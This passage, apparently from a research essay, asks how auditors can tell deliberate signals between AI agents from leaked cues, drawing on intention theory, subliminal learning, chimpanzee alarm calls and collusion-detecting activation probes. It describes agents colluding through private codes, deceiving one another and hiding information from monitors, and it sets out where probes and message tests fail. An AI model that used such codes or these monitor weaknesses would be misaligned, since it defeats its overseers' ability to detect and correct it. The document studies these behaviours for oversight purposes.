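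Ward and colleagues object that the earlier definition can count results as intended even when the agent has no control over them. They imagine a recommender system that earns more the longer its user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the system. The definition implies that the system intends the user to watch only in those cases, even though it did nothing to make the user fall asleep.

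Their solution is to fix an outcome only in particular circumstances. They illustrate it with a spy who has infiltrated an enemy navy and sends signals to lead its submarines into a minefield, which may be to the east or the west. When the mines are in the east, the spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east. But if a signal never arrives and a submarine goes east by chance, he did not intentionally cause that, because it would have happened whatever he sent.

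Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is a cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. That model may be wrong. For example, a seller may send coded remarks to a partner that stopped reading them weeks ago. A test on the partner will then find that the remarks have no effect, even though the seller is trying to have one.

#### Inferring intention from behaviour

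Nobody can easily inspect an AI system's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. Let Γ(E) be what the agent does in environment E. If E′ is the same environment with an outcome fixed at the value the agent would have brought about, and no smaller change would do, the agent behaviourally intends that outcome if

Γ(E) ≠ Γ(E′)

This agrees with their definition in terms of beliefs if the agent behaves optimally in every changed environment and abandons its original behaviour whenever another is equally good. The second assumption is strong for messages, because when the receiver's action is certain anyway, the sender in world 3 has no reason to send 1 but also no reason to stop. If sending a message carries a penalty, a sender that otherwise cares only about the receiver's action should stop.

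Even in a simple trained agent, the function of a behaviour can differ from the agent's reason for choosing it. Ward and colleagues discuss agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. During one agent's training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end as usual. Training had favoured running right because it led to the coin, so the function of running right was to reach the coin. But the agent's behaviour suggests it was aiming for the end of the level.

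### Signals that the audience should recognise

Grice set a higher standard in "Meaning" (1957). Roughly, a person means something by an utterance if they intend it to produce a response in an audience, intend the audience to recognise this intention, and intend that recognition to be part of the reason for the response. The dinner guest who looks pointedly at the clock meets all three conditions. He wants his wife to start saying goodbye, and he wants her to do it because she sees that he wants it.

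In one of Grice's examples, a man leaves somebody else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will suspect its owner. The man acts deliberately to influence the detective, but he hasn't told the detective anything in Grice's sense, because he needs the detective not to recognise his intention.

The three accounts give different answers about several cases:

| Case | Signal by function | Chosen for its effect | Meant in Grice's sense |
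|---|---|---|---|
| Clever Hans's trainer moves involuntarily | No | No | No |
| A dog bares its teeth | Yes | Not necessarily | Probably not |
| A frozen network plays the referential game | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| A bullfighter waves his cape | No | Yes | No |
| A murderer plants a handkerchief | No | Yes | No |
| A guest looks at the clock | Debatable | Yes | Yes |

For an auditor, the most useful standard is whether the sender chose the signal. Grice's conditions would exclude an agent that plants a false entry in a shared log to mislead another agent, though this is at least as worrying as sending an agreed code. They also require the sender to intend its audience to hold certain beliefs about the sender's intentions, which would be hard to establish for a language model. They still help separate collusion, where the partner is supposed to recognize the sender's intention, from manipulation,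 where the target usually isn't.

### Why message interventions cannot identify purpose

If a deliberate signal is one that the sender chose for its effect, replacing messages cannot show that a signal is deliberate. The argument has five premises:

1. A message intervention overrides whatever the sender produced. In the causal diagram, it removes every arrow into the message, including any arrow from the sender's purpose.
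2. Once the tester has set the message to m, the receiver's action depends only on m, on the receiver's policy π, and on the other things the receiver observes, o. In symbols, P(a | do(m), o) = π(a | o, m).
3. Two senders with different purposes can face the same receiver in the same situations. Setting the message to m then gives the same result for both.
4. Averages such as the causal influence of communication also depend on p(m | s), the probability that the sender sends m in situation s. If this is the same for both senders, the averages are the same too.
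5. Two senders can have the same p(m | s) for different reasons.

The tester therefore cannot use the result of any message intervention, or any average of such results, to tell which of the two senders they are dealing with.

In Worlds 2 and 3, for example, the senders send the same messages to identical receivers, so blanks, noise, swapped messages and paraphrases will have the same effects in both worlds. Adding an outsider doesn't distinguish the two worlds either, because the outsider is another receiver.

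Denamganaï's market is a real experiment with the same structure. A random schedule picked every coded letter, although the seller that supposedly sent them had read the code and had a motive to use it, since it would earn a bonus if the pair did well. The partner-outsider gap would have been just as large if a model had written the same messages in the same situations to steer its partner.

Denamganaï acknowledges that the experiment does not show that an AI speaker would invent such a code or keep it hidden. But elsewhere in the paper he argues that a positive gap would incriminate both the speaker and the partner. That is reasonable for the partner, which acts on the code, but his own experiment is a counterexample for the speaker.

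Premise 2 can fail in a long test. If the sender notices that its partner is behaving strangely and changes its later messages, those messages may reveal something about its purpose, but that evidence comes from the sender's reaction, not the receiver's. Premise 5 is also limited, because the two senders need to match only in the situations the tester has observed. Reversing the receiver's code, as in the coin example, can tell them apart. The argument therefore leaves purpose observable, but the tester has to change what the sender can expect its messages to achieve, and then watch the sender.

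### Could a private code be an accident?

One could object that a private code is itself evidence of a plan, because two agents don't share an arbitrary code by coincidence. Suppose a sender uses eight opening phrases, each of which means "hold" or "lower", and the partner understands all eight. If the partner had guessed each meaning by tossing a coin, the chance of getting all eight right would be 1 in 256.

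This is correct, but it shows only that the code has an origin. A code can come from training, like the opaque codes that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, from two urns that nobody planned to coordinate, or from habit, as it does for the colleagues who say "Heads up" when a refund needs approval. Codes can also evolve, and *From Cues to Signals* (Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues, 2014) describes the current theory that many signalling systems developed from existing cues. In the paper's computer simulation, predators rapidly evolved responses to cues in their prey, and the prey could evolve to change their own appearance.

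Secrecy does not prove that a signal is deliberate either. When Anwar and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning an applicant's nationality, it learned to convey the nationality through tone. Training against a monitor can favour whatever the monitor misses, even if no agent decides to hide anything.

How much a code should change an auditor's mind depends on how often codes arise for other reasons. Suppose that 10% of agent pairs deliberately collude, and half of those develop a private code. If 10% of the remaining pairs develop a harmless shorthand, the probability that a pair with a code is colluding is

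0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09) ≈ 36%

If only one in a thousand of the remaining pairs develops a shorthand, the probability is about 98%. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection depends on shorthand being rare. That seems doubtful for agents that work together for a long time and keep notes, but more plausible for two agents that have never met.

The origin of a code also doesn't determine why a sender uses it on a given day. The refund agent's "Heads up" may have started as a habit, but if the agent later writes "FYI" above a fraudulent refund because it expects the message to make its colleague skip the approval, the message is deliberate. Conversely, two agents may invent a code on purpose and keep using it out of habit after it has stopped being useful to them.

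### Subliminal learning

Subliminal learning is a good test of these accounts because information reaches a receiver through data that looks meaningless, even to people who know what to look for. Cloud and colleagues published a study of it in *Nature* in 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), they prompted a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, had it produce purely numerical data, and trained a student model on the numbers. When asked, the student named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite.

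The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. A student of a misaligned teacher produced harmful outputs even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the data. The effect occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model.

A student that is a copy of the teacher picks up the preference from the numbers, while a different model, tested as the outsider, mostly doesn't. A tester who compared the two readers might well take this for a private code.

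#### Why a shared starting point helps

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise Cloud and colleagues' theoretical explanation in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, then under suitable conditions, training the student on any of the teacher's outputs moves it in a direction aligned with the teacher.

A simplified version takes a few lines. The student has weights θ, and training has changed the teacher's weights to θ + d, where d is small and includes whatever made the teacher love owls. On a given input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. One step of gradient descent on half the squared difference, with step size η, changes the student's weights by

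s = η JᵀJd

How far this step agrees with the teacher's change is given by

s · d = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whether the input is about owls or numbers. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this is no longer guaranteed.

This version assumes that training changed the teacher, but in the main experiment only a prompt did. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes Blank and colleagues' related explanation for prompted teachers. The teacher's prompt has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, and the student learns a similar vector from the teacher's outputs.

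Others have looked for the information in the data itself. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) lists two rival theories. Zur and colleagues attribute the effect to entanglement between tokens, while Schrodi and colleagues attribute it to a few *divergence tokens*, positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have predicted different tokens. Hiding these positions from the student removes most of the transfer.

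#### How much depends on shared weights

Tang and colleagues varied what the teacher and student had in common, using small base models from two families, Pythia and OLMo. They trained teachers to prefer a particular animal, then compared each student with control students whose teachers lacked the preference. The "share" below is the percentage of students that favoured the animal more than every control did. The "gain" is the median increase in the animal's probability among those students, in percentage points.

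| What teacher and student share | Pythia share | Pythia gain | OLMo share | OLMo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Pretraining data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

For Pythia, the pretraining data differed only in its order, while for OLMo the texts themselves differed.

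Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, although it is much stronger between copies of the same model. The gains make the weaker conditions look better than they were, because they leave out every student that failed to beat the controls. Tang and colleagues also found the effect without LoRA, which is evidence against LoRA being the cause.

They also built sequences that no teacher had written. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's answers, then replaced all the numbers in an ordinary model's answers with random draws from that distribution. Each number was independent of the prompt and of the other numbers. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo, so for some models, at least, number frequencies alone can pass on much of a preference. In larger, instruction-tuned models, however, earlier researchers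 had found that shuffling the teacher's numbers across its answers removed most of the effect.

#### Which accounts does it satisfy?

The teacher's numbers are not signals in the functional sense, because the student's later preferences don't feed back to the teacher, so no process selected the numbers for their effect. They also fail the biologists' strict definition of a cue, because training rewarded the student for predicting numbers, not for picking up a preference. They are cues only in the looser sense that they contain readable information, though the teacher did not produce them in order to be read.

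The signals in the teacher's numbers don't appear to be deliberate. The teacher's instructions were to have a favourite animal and to continue some numbers, and neither task depends on what a student does. The researchers did not test this by telling the teacher that the student would love owls whatever numbers it wrote. But the explanations based on weights and activations don't require the teacher to intend anything, and the randomly drawn numbers had no author who could have intended the effect.

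A different set-up could change both conclusions. If a developer repeatedly kept the teachers that passed on their favourites most reliably to their students, later teachers' numbers would have a function, much as a dog's bared teeth do. If a teacher knew that its numbers would train its successor, and changed them when it learned that the successor would read them differently, it would be choosing them for their effect. The student would learn to prefer owls in both of these cases and in the original one, and the data alone might not show which case it was.

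It is also unclear what the student acquires. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most studies use teachers that like the thing in question, such as owls, so their results don't show whether the student learns to like owls or just to think of them. The trait is fragile too. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* cites findings that it disappears when the student's system prompt differs between training and testing.

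### Doubts about intention in language models

Some researchers avoid attributing intentions to language models. Ward and colleagues cite Murray Shanahan's warning against applying words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" to AI systems as though they were people. They also mention Pacchiardi and colleagues, who defined lying by language models without reference to intention because the concept isn't clearly defined for such models.

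Ward and colleagues think their behavioural definition avoids the problem because it makes claims about intention testable. They tried it on GPT-4, now an old model, by giving the model the goal of making the user say "banana" once. When the user asked about breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user had already suggested a banana, it stopped hinting and agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting. The apple case is a useful control because it shows that GPT-4 wasn't just reacting to the mention of fruit.

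A sceptic can object that the behavioural definition of intention is too easy to meet. A thermostat stops heating if somebody else has warmed the room, so by this definition it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say it is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent. They also admit that it is unclear how closely language models resemble one.

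Another example from Ward and colleagues supports the sceptics. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, because it stopped once the user had the knowledge. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have led GPT-4 to identify the subject of the text, or may have changed the balance between being helpful and avoiding harm. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Almost any change to a prompt may have such side effects, so one changed reply is weak evidence of intention.

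Whose intention a test reveals is also debatable. In the banana game, the researchers supplied the goal, and the model may have been producing the text that a person with that goal would write, so a sceptic might say that the purpose belonged to the researchers. This matters for deciding who is to blame, but less for deciding what to do about the agents. If a model playing a colluding seller moves to a new channel when the old one closes, it will harm buyers as much as a seller that intends to collude.

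Auditors can describe what the sender does without deciding whether it intends anything in the way a person does. Suppose a seller stops making coded remarks when a regulation fixes its partner's price, and resumes when the regulation lapses. If ordinary changes to the seller's prompt don't have the same effect, the auditor has good reason to say that the remarks depend on whether they can influence the partner's price.

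## Tests on the sender

In every test on the sender, the tester changes what a message can achieve, makes sure the sender knows about the change, and watches whether the sender's messages change too. A regulation can create the same conditions without a tester, as when it fixes the price a seller's partner charges and the seller stops making coded remarks.

### Six changes and their predictions

| What the tester does | A sender that leaks a cue | A sender that signals deliberately |
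|---|---|---|
| Removes the audience | Carries on | Stops |
| Makes the receiver unresponsive | Carries on | Repeats itself or tries something else, then perhaps gives up |
| Reverses how the receiver reads messages | Keeps the same messages | Swaps its messages |
| Tells the receiver the content beforehand | Carries on | Stops, if it wanted the receiver to know |
| Guarantees the outcome, whatever the sender does | Carries on | Stops, if sending costs it anything |
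| Changes the sender's payoff | Carries on | Sends whatever now pays |

Some of these predictions distinguish signals from cues better than others. An audience can affect a cue as well as a signal. For example, a poker player's hands may shake more when other people are at the table. An animal that gets no response may call louder out of frustration. A reversal is harder to explain without deliberate signaling. Nerves might change how much the player shakes, but they would not make him switch from shaking on good cards to shaking on bad ones because an opponent had begun to misread him.

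Telling the receiver can affect the sender's behavior differently from guaranteeing the outcome, which helps to show what the sender wants. Suppose a woman shouts to a friend that the bus is coming, but he already knows and is dawdling. She will stop shouting if she only wanted to inform him, and keep shouting if she wants him to catch the bus. An auditor could use the same comparison to find out whether a seller wants its partner to know its plans or wants the partner to raise its own price.

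### The coin with a small fee

The coin example needs two additions before the guaranteed-outcome test can work. The sender may now stay silent, in which case the receiver guesses and matches the coin half the time. Each message also costs the sender 0.1 points. In world 3, where the sender chooses its message for its effect, it earns 1 point if the receiver's action matches the coin. If the coin shows heads, its expected points are:

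| Situation | Send 1 | Send 0 | Stay silent | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary receiver | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | Send 1 |
| Receiver reads messages in reverse | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Send 0 |
| Action will match the coin anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | Stay silent |
| Messages no longer reach the receiver | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Stay silent |
| Sender earns its point for a mismatch | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | Send 0 |

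The fee gives the sender a reason to stop signaling when the outcome is certain. It has to stay below 0.5, because otherwise the sender would be silent even with an ordinary receiver.

If the leaking sender of world 2 can't control its output, it will pay the fee and emit 1 on heads in all five situations. If it can, it will stop sending as soon as the tester introduces the fee, because it gained nothing from its messages. Guaranteeing the outcome changes neither result. The tester should introduce the fee first, let the messages settle, and only then guarantee the outcome. If the tester did both at once, a leaking sender that stopped to avoid the fee could look like a deliberate one.

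A sender that earns its point for describing the coin accurately would also send 1 in all five situations, so these tests can't distinguish it from a sender that leaks uncontrollably. Rewarding false descriptions instead would distinguish them, because only the first would switch to sending 0.

The predictions depend on what the sender expects, so the tester can leave the receiver unchanged and just tell the sender that the receiver now reads messages in reverse. This prevents the receiver's reactions from influencing the sender during the test, but the sender may not believe what it is told. If the sender is a language model, the tester can check this by telling a separate copy the same thing and asking it what the receiver will do after each message.

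### How soon the sender adjusts

A sender that swaps its messages in the first round after the notice, before seeing any results, is using information about the receiver. One that swaps them after a run of failures may only be learning by trial and error. If a sender swaps them only after retraining, the training process selected the new messages for their effect, so they are signals by function.

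The urn agents can be slow to adapt by trial and error. Suppose the sender's urn for heads holds 99 balls marked 1 and one ball marked 0, and the receiver then permanently reverses its reading. Drawing a 1 now fails and adds nothing. Drawing a 0 succeeds and adds another 0, but at first this happens in only 1% of rounds with heads. With n balls marked 0 in the urn, the next success takes (99 + n)/n rounds with heads on average. Summing this from n = 1 to n = 98 gives about 610 such rounds before the urn holds equal numbers of each ball. The sender in world 3 would switch in the first round if it knew about the reversal.

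Switching at once is not conclusive either. A developer could train a network with both ordinary and reversed receivers and a marker showing which one it faces. The frozen network would then switch immediately by following a rule it learned in training. A better test is a change the sender did not meet in training. If there are five messages, a receiver can match them to five meanings in 120 ways. A sender that trained with 20 of these arrangements and gets the other 100 right at the first attempt must be doing more than looking up a stored answer.

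Slow adjustment doesn't prove that a message is a cue. After a light switch is moved, people will keep reaching for the old place for days, even though they are trying to turn on the light.

### Chimpanzees and model snakes

Researchers who study animals can't explain a new rule to their subjects, so they mostly vary the audience and what it knows. The usual criteria come from psychologists who studied infants too young to talk, and researchers later applied them to the gestures of great apes. Schel, Townsend and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzee Alarm Call Production Meets Key Criteria for Intentionality*, list five:

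- *Social use*: the signal depends on whether anyone is present, on who it is, or on what they are doing.
- *Sensitivity to attention*: the animal makes a visual signal only when the recipient can see it.
- *Manipulation of attention*: the animal first gets the attention of a recipient that is looking elsewhere.
- *Audience checking*: the animal looks at the recipient before signalling, or looks back and forth between the recipient and the thing it is signalling about.
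- *Persistence*: the animal repeats the signal, or tries a different one, until it gets what it wants.

The criteria about attention apply only to visual signals. Schel and colleagues warn that most of these behaviours have simpler explanations when only one is present. Company may make an animal more excited, for instance, or the animal may have learned to gesture whenever it sees a face. They therefore look for several of the behaviours together.

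Researchers also use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's levels of intentionality. An animal that calls because it is frightened has *zero-order* intentionality. One that calls to make others move away from a predator has *first-order* intentionality, and one that calls because it wants an unaware companion to know about the predator has *second-order* intentionality. A deliberate signal, as defined here, needs only the first order.

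#### Calling until everyone is safe

Schel and colleagues made a model python from real snakeskin and hid it beside a trail in Uganda's Budongo Forest. When a chimpanzee came within two metres, they pulled the snake out of the leaves with a fishing line. Seven chimpanzees met the snake three times each, once alone, once at the front of a group and once at the back. Six others met it once. The 13 chimpanzees gave 876 quiet calls, known as soft huus, and 397 louder ones, which the researchers divided into alarm huus and waa barks.

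The soft huus looked much like a cue. In the first eight seconds, five of the seven chimpanzees gave them when alone and six of the seven when in company. Among 87 pairings of a chimpanzee that had seen the snake with one that arrived later, soft huus increased after the arrival in only two.

The louder calls increased in nine of the pairings, significantly more often when the newcomer was a friend (p = 0.002). The caller's distance from the snake made no detectable difference. Chimpanzees were also more likely to look at a companion just before a series of loud calls than before soft huus.

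To test persistence, the researchers compared the ten seconds after a caller stopped with the rest of the trial. Others nearby counted as safe if they were up a tree, more than 10 metres from the snake or visibly aware of it. For the median caller, everyone else was safe 100% of the time just after the calling stopped, compared with 40% in the rest of the trial (p = 0.011). Callers were not significantly more likely to be moving away from the snake just after they stopped, so a fall in their own danger doesn't seem to explain why they stopped.

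Schel and colleagues conclude that the two louder calls are intentional, at least to the first order. The evidence for these calls is weaker than the list of criteria suggests. In three of the seven trials that began with a chimpanzee alone, others soon called or approached, so the comparison between solitary and social trials could cover only the first eight seconds. The louder calls took almost a minute or more to appear on average, so the simplest test, removing the audience, applied in practice only to the soft huus, which failed it. The researchers also only observed, and did not control, when the others became safe. Callers may have stopped for another reason that tended to coincide with safety, such as the time since the snake appeared.

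#### Knowledge or behaviour

Crockford, Wittig and colleagues (2012), in *Wild chimpanzees inform ignorant group members of danger*, varied what the audience knew. They placed a model viper in the path of wild chimpanzees and observed 33 of them. The chimpanzees were significantly more likely to call if their companions hadn't seen the snake or hadn't been there when others called. The caller's arousal and the risk to its companions affected how fast it called, but did not significantly explain whether it called. The researchers concluded that chimpanzees keep track of what others know and call to inform them.

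Schel and colleagues objected that the callers could have been reacting to their companions' behaviour. When companions knew nothing about the snake, the callers had often only just discovered it too, so their calls may have expressed fear. The most important comparison therefore involved callers that already knew about the snake. These callers called more to companions that had heard a call but not seen the snake than to companions that had seen it. But in these cases the companion was always walking towards the snake, and one that hadn't seen it may have walked too fast or too confidently. Chimpanzees sometimes react with fear to companions that behave oddly, so the way the companion walked may have triggered the calls.

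The objection applies to language models too. A sender that explains more when its partner asks a confused question may be responding to the question rather than to an estimate of what the partner knows.

Crockford, Wittig and Zuberbühler (2017), in *Vocalizing in chimpanzees is influenced by social-cognitive processes*, answered the objection by removing the companion. A hidden loudspeaker played a group member's recorded call to a chimpanzee walking along a path. The recording was either a "rest hoo", which chimpanzees give when nothing is wrong, or one or more "alert hoos", which suggest that the caller has seen a snake. On average 26 seconds after the recording, the chimpanzee came to a model viper. The loudspeaker played nothing more, so the chimpanzee had no further behaviour from the caller to read.

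The ten chimpanzees gave more alert hoos after hearing the rest hoo, when the imaginary companion seemed not to know about the snake (p = 0.009, from 21 trials). They were also more likely to move to where they could see both the snake and the loudspeaker area, and to look back and forth between them. The difference in whether they called at all was less clear (p = 0.082).

A chimpanzee that has just heard an alarm may be less startled when it sees a snake. Crockford and colleagues argue against this explanation because the chimpanzees called more slowly after a rest hoo, not faster. They admit they can't completely exclude other explanations. The chimpanzees could have learned to react in certain ways to certain sounds and to snakes, or they could have thought of the companion as being in danger without thinking about what it knew. Taylor, Adue and colleagues (2024), in *The motivation to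 inform others*, raise the related problem that experiments with natural dangers can't control for what the animals have already experienced, and they used an unusually large spider instead of a snake.

The dispute over whether chimpanzees understand that others can be ignorant matters less to an auditor than to someone who studies animal minds. A chimpanzee that calls to get a companion out of danger is choosing its call for the effect, with or without that understanding. *Information transfer efficiency differs in wild chimpanzees and bonobos, but not social cognition* notes that most studies of alarm calls leave the question of mental states open.

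The 2012 trials also provided some evidence that the signals work. Crockford and colleagues reanalysed 37 cases from them. Companions passed within a metre of the snake, apparently without noticing it, in 6 of the 15 cases with no signal and in none of the 22 with one. In 14 cases the signaller placed itself where it could watch both the snake and its companions. It always kept this up until they had seen the snake, and it stopped as they were leaving in only two cases. This is close to the result expected from the test of telling the receiver beforehand, although here, too, the experimenters did not control when the companions found out.

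### Giving language models a reason to change

Language models are easier to test than chimpanzees because a tester can save the sender's context, add a sentence to it and sample the sender's next message hundreds of times. Ward and colleagues' banana test was a guaranteed-outcome test of this kind.

Researchers could run most of the other tests in a market like Denamganaï's, provided that the sender's model wrote its own messages. Each message would carry a small fee. Some copies of the sender would learn that the partner had swapped the meanings of the code, others that the exchange had fixed the partner's price for the next hour, and others that the sender's bonus no longer depended on the partner's profit. A deliberate sender should swap its code in the first case and stop using it in the other two.

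An added sentence can have side effects, so the tester also needs a notice that leaves the message's effect unchanged. In an invented example, a seller makes the coded remark in 80% of runs. The rate falls to 20% when the seller is told that the exchange fixes the partner's price, and to 70% when it is told that the exchange fixes the price of a seller that doesn't know the code. The relevant effect is the 50-point difference between the two notices, not the 60-point fall from the original rate. With 100 runs for each notice, the standard error of that difference is about 6 points.

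Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, changed the goals of language-model senders in a simulation where agents gather resources and talk freely. The agents ran on GPT-5.4, and their prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Over 6,000 observations, each covering one agent in one round, the shares of deceptive messages were:

| Goals within the group | Deceptive messages |
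|---|---|
| Aligned | 28.65% |
| Competitive | 21.65% |
| Mixed | 19.31% |

Surprisingly, agents with the same goals deceived each other most, partly because competitive agents withdrew from conversation and hoarded resources. The gap between aligned and competitive agents was 0.65 standard deviations when measured per message and 2.22 when measured per opportunity to send one. A tester who analyses only the messages agents send will therefore miss much of their response to a change in goals. In the coin example, the correct response to a guaranteed outcome is silence, so the tester has to record silence as a choice.

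The comparison does not isolate the effect of the sender's payoff, because changing a whole group's goals also changes whom each agent is talking to. A cleaner test would change one agent's goal and keep the other agents and their information the same.

### Stated plans

Auditors may not be able to replace these experiments by reading the sender's private notes for its reasons. According to Shi and colleagues, earlier tests based on game theory found that models overwhelmingly plan their deceptions, since their private plans reveal the intention before they make a public commitment. Shi and colleagues suspected that the design of the tests might have caused this result.

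In their simulation, the relation between plans and deception depended on the agents' goals. Groups with aligned goals had 4.23 impulsive rounds for every premeditated one, so about 19% were premeditated. In competitive groups the ratio was nearly reversed, and about 80% were premeditated. Between 61% and 93% of premeditated rounds contained no deceptive message, because the agents had planned to withhold something rather than say something false.

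If an evaluation requires every agent to make a public commitment, an agent can't hide something by staying silent. It has to make a false commitment, and its notes will then look like a plan to lie. In a freer setting, the same agent might have said nothing. Shi and colleagues' results therefore suggest that the rules of earlier tests caused some of the planned lies in them.

An agent's plans are unreliable evidence of whether its messages are deliberate. Nakamura and colleagues' agents wrote plans to collude and often didn't carry them out. A message may also be deliberate without a plan, just as a person can lie on the spur of the moment.

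A tester can check whether a sender's written plan affects its messages. Running the same agents with and without a request to write down their plans shows whether the request changes their messages. The tester can also edit a plan, for example by replacing "get my partner to hold its price" with "get my partner to lower its price", and sample the message again. If the message changes to match, the written plan influences what the sender says. But the tester wrote the new plan, so this doesn't show that the sender would have formed such a plan by itself.

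### Activation probes

A model's internal activations could reveal a purpose that it never states. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues built a benchmark for this called NARCBench. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents colluded, combined the probe scores of all the agents in a group, and applied the result to different tasks without retraining.

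One of these tasks was blackjack, with agents that counted cards together and signalled in public. For each of the four models tested, the best probe method separated colluding runs from control runs with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Language models that read only the transcripts could not separate them without examples. Even with a few examples from the probes' training data, Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. The probe figures are slightly high because they come from the best of several methods for each model, whereas an auditor would have to choose a method in advance and no single method was best for all four.

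The near-perfect scores are not evidence that the probes detected a purpose. The French technology site Clubic points out that the researchers had explicitly asked the blackjack agents to cooperate in secret. Before each session, the agents also used a private channel to agree on how to communicate during the next eight hands. The colluding runs therefore differed from the controls in the agents' instructions, private conversations and signals, and a probe could have used any of these differences.

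*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* reports that the probes transferred only partially to tasks where collusion emerged without instructions. An auditor would most need a probe in such tasks, because in one of them the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

Mohsin and Rahman's experiments show how much such a difference can matter. In some runs, agents received the instruction but refused it, neither making a private deal nor voting for the colluders' option. Even a probe trained with refusers flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which agents colluded. When Mohsin and Rahman used the probe as a live alarm, it usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived, before the agents had much chance to act.

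However, probes can respond to more than an instruction. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned a model on the replies of colluding agents, with the instruction removed, and then gave every agent the same honest prompt. Agents trained on the colluders' replies voted for the colluders' option 96% of the time in a pilot, while agents trained on honest replies never did. The probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995. It did almost as well (0.991) on messages from before any colluder had argued for that option in public. This suggests that the probe detects a goal in the weights, although it could be detecting some other trace of the colluders' replies.

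They also removed the direction that the probe reads from the activations while the colluders were writing, which reduced the colluders' success rate from 41% to 26%. When they removed a random direction instead, the rate was 43%. Adding the probe's direction to agents that had refused didn't make them collude, even at strengths that garbled the text. The model therefore seems to use this direction when it colludes, but the direction alone isn't enough to produce collusion.

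These results concern whether an agent has a collusive goal, but an agent with such a goal may still send many ordinary messages. Mohsin and Rahman trained one probe on agents' free choices, but even that probe learned from votes and private agreements, not from the agents' reasons for sending particular messages. Its worst false alarms came from agents that were coordinating honestly, so it may detect private agreement more than secret intentions.

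A probe for deliberate signals would need different training data. The tester could collect activations from a sender writing the same remark in two situations, one where the remark can still affect the partner's price and one where the exchange has fixed that price. Both prompts should include a notice that the exchange has fixed a seller's price, since the probe could otherwise succeed by detecting the notice, and they should differ only in whether that seller is the partner. The probe could still rely on the partner's name in the notice, so the tester would have to change the names and wording between training and testing. The tester would also have to check that the probe's score predicts whether the sender stops making a remark when it starts to carry a penalty.
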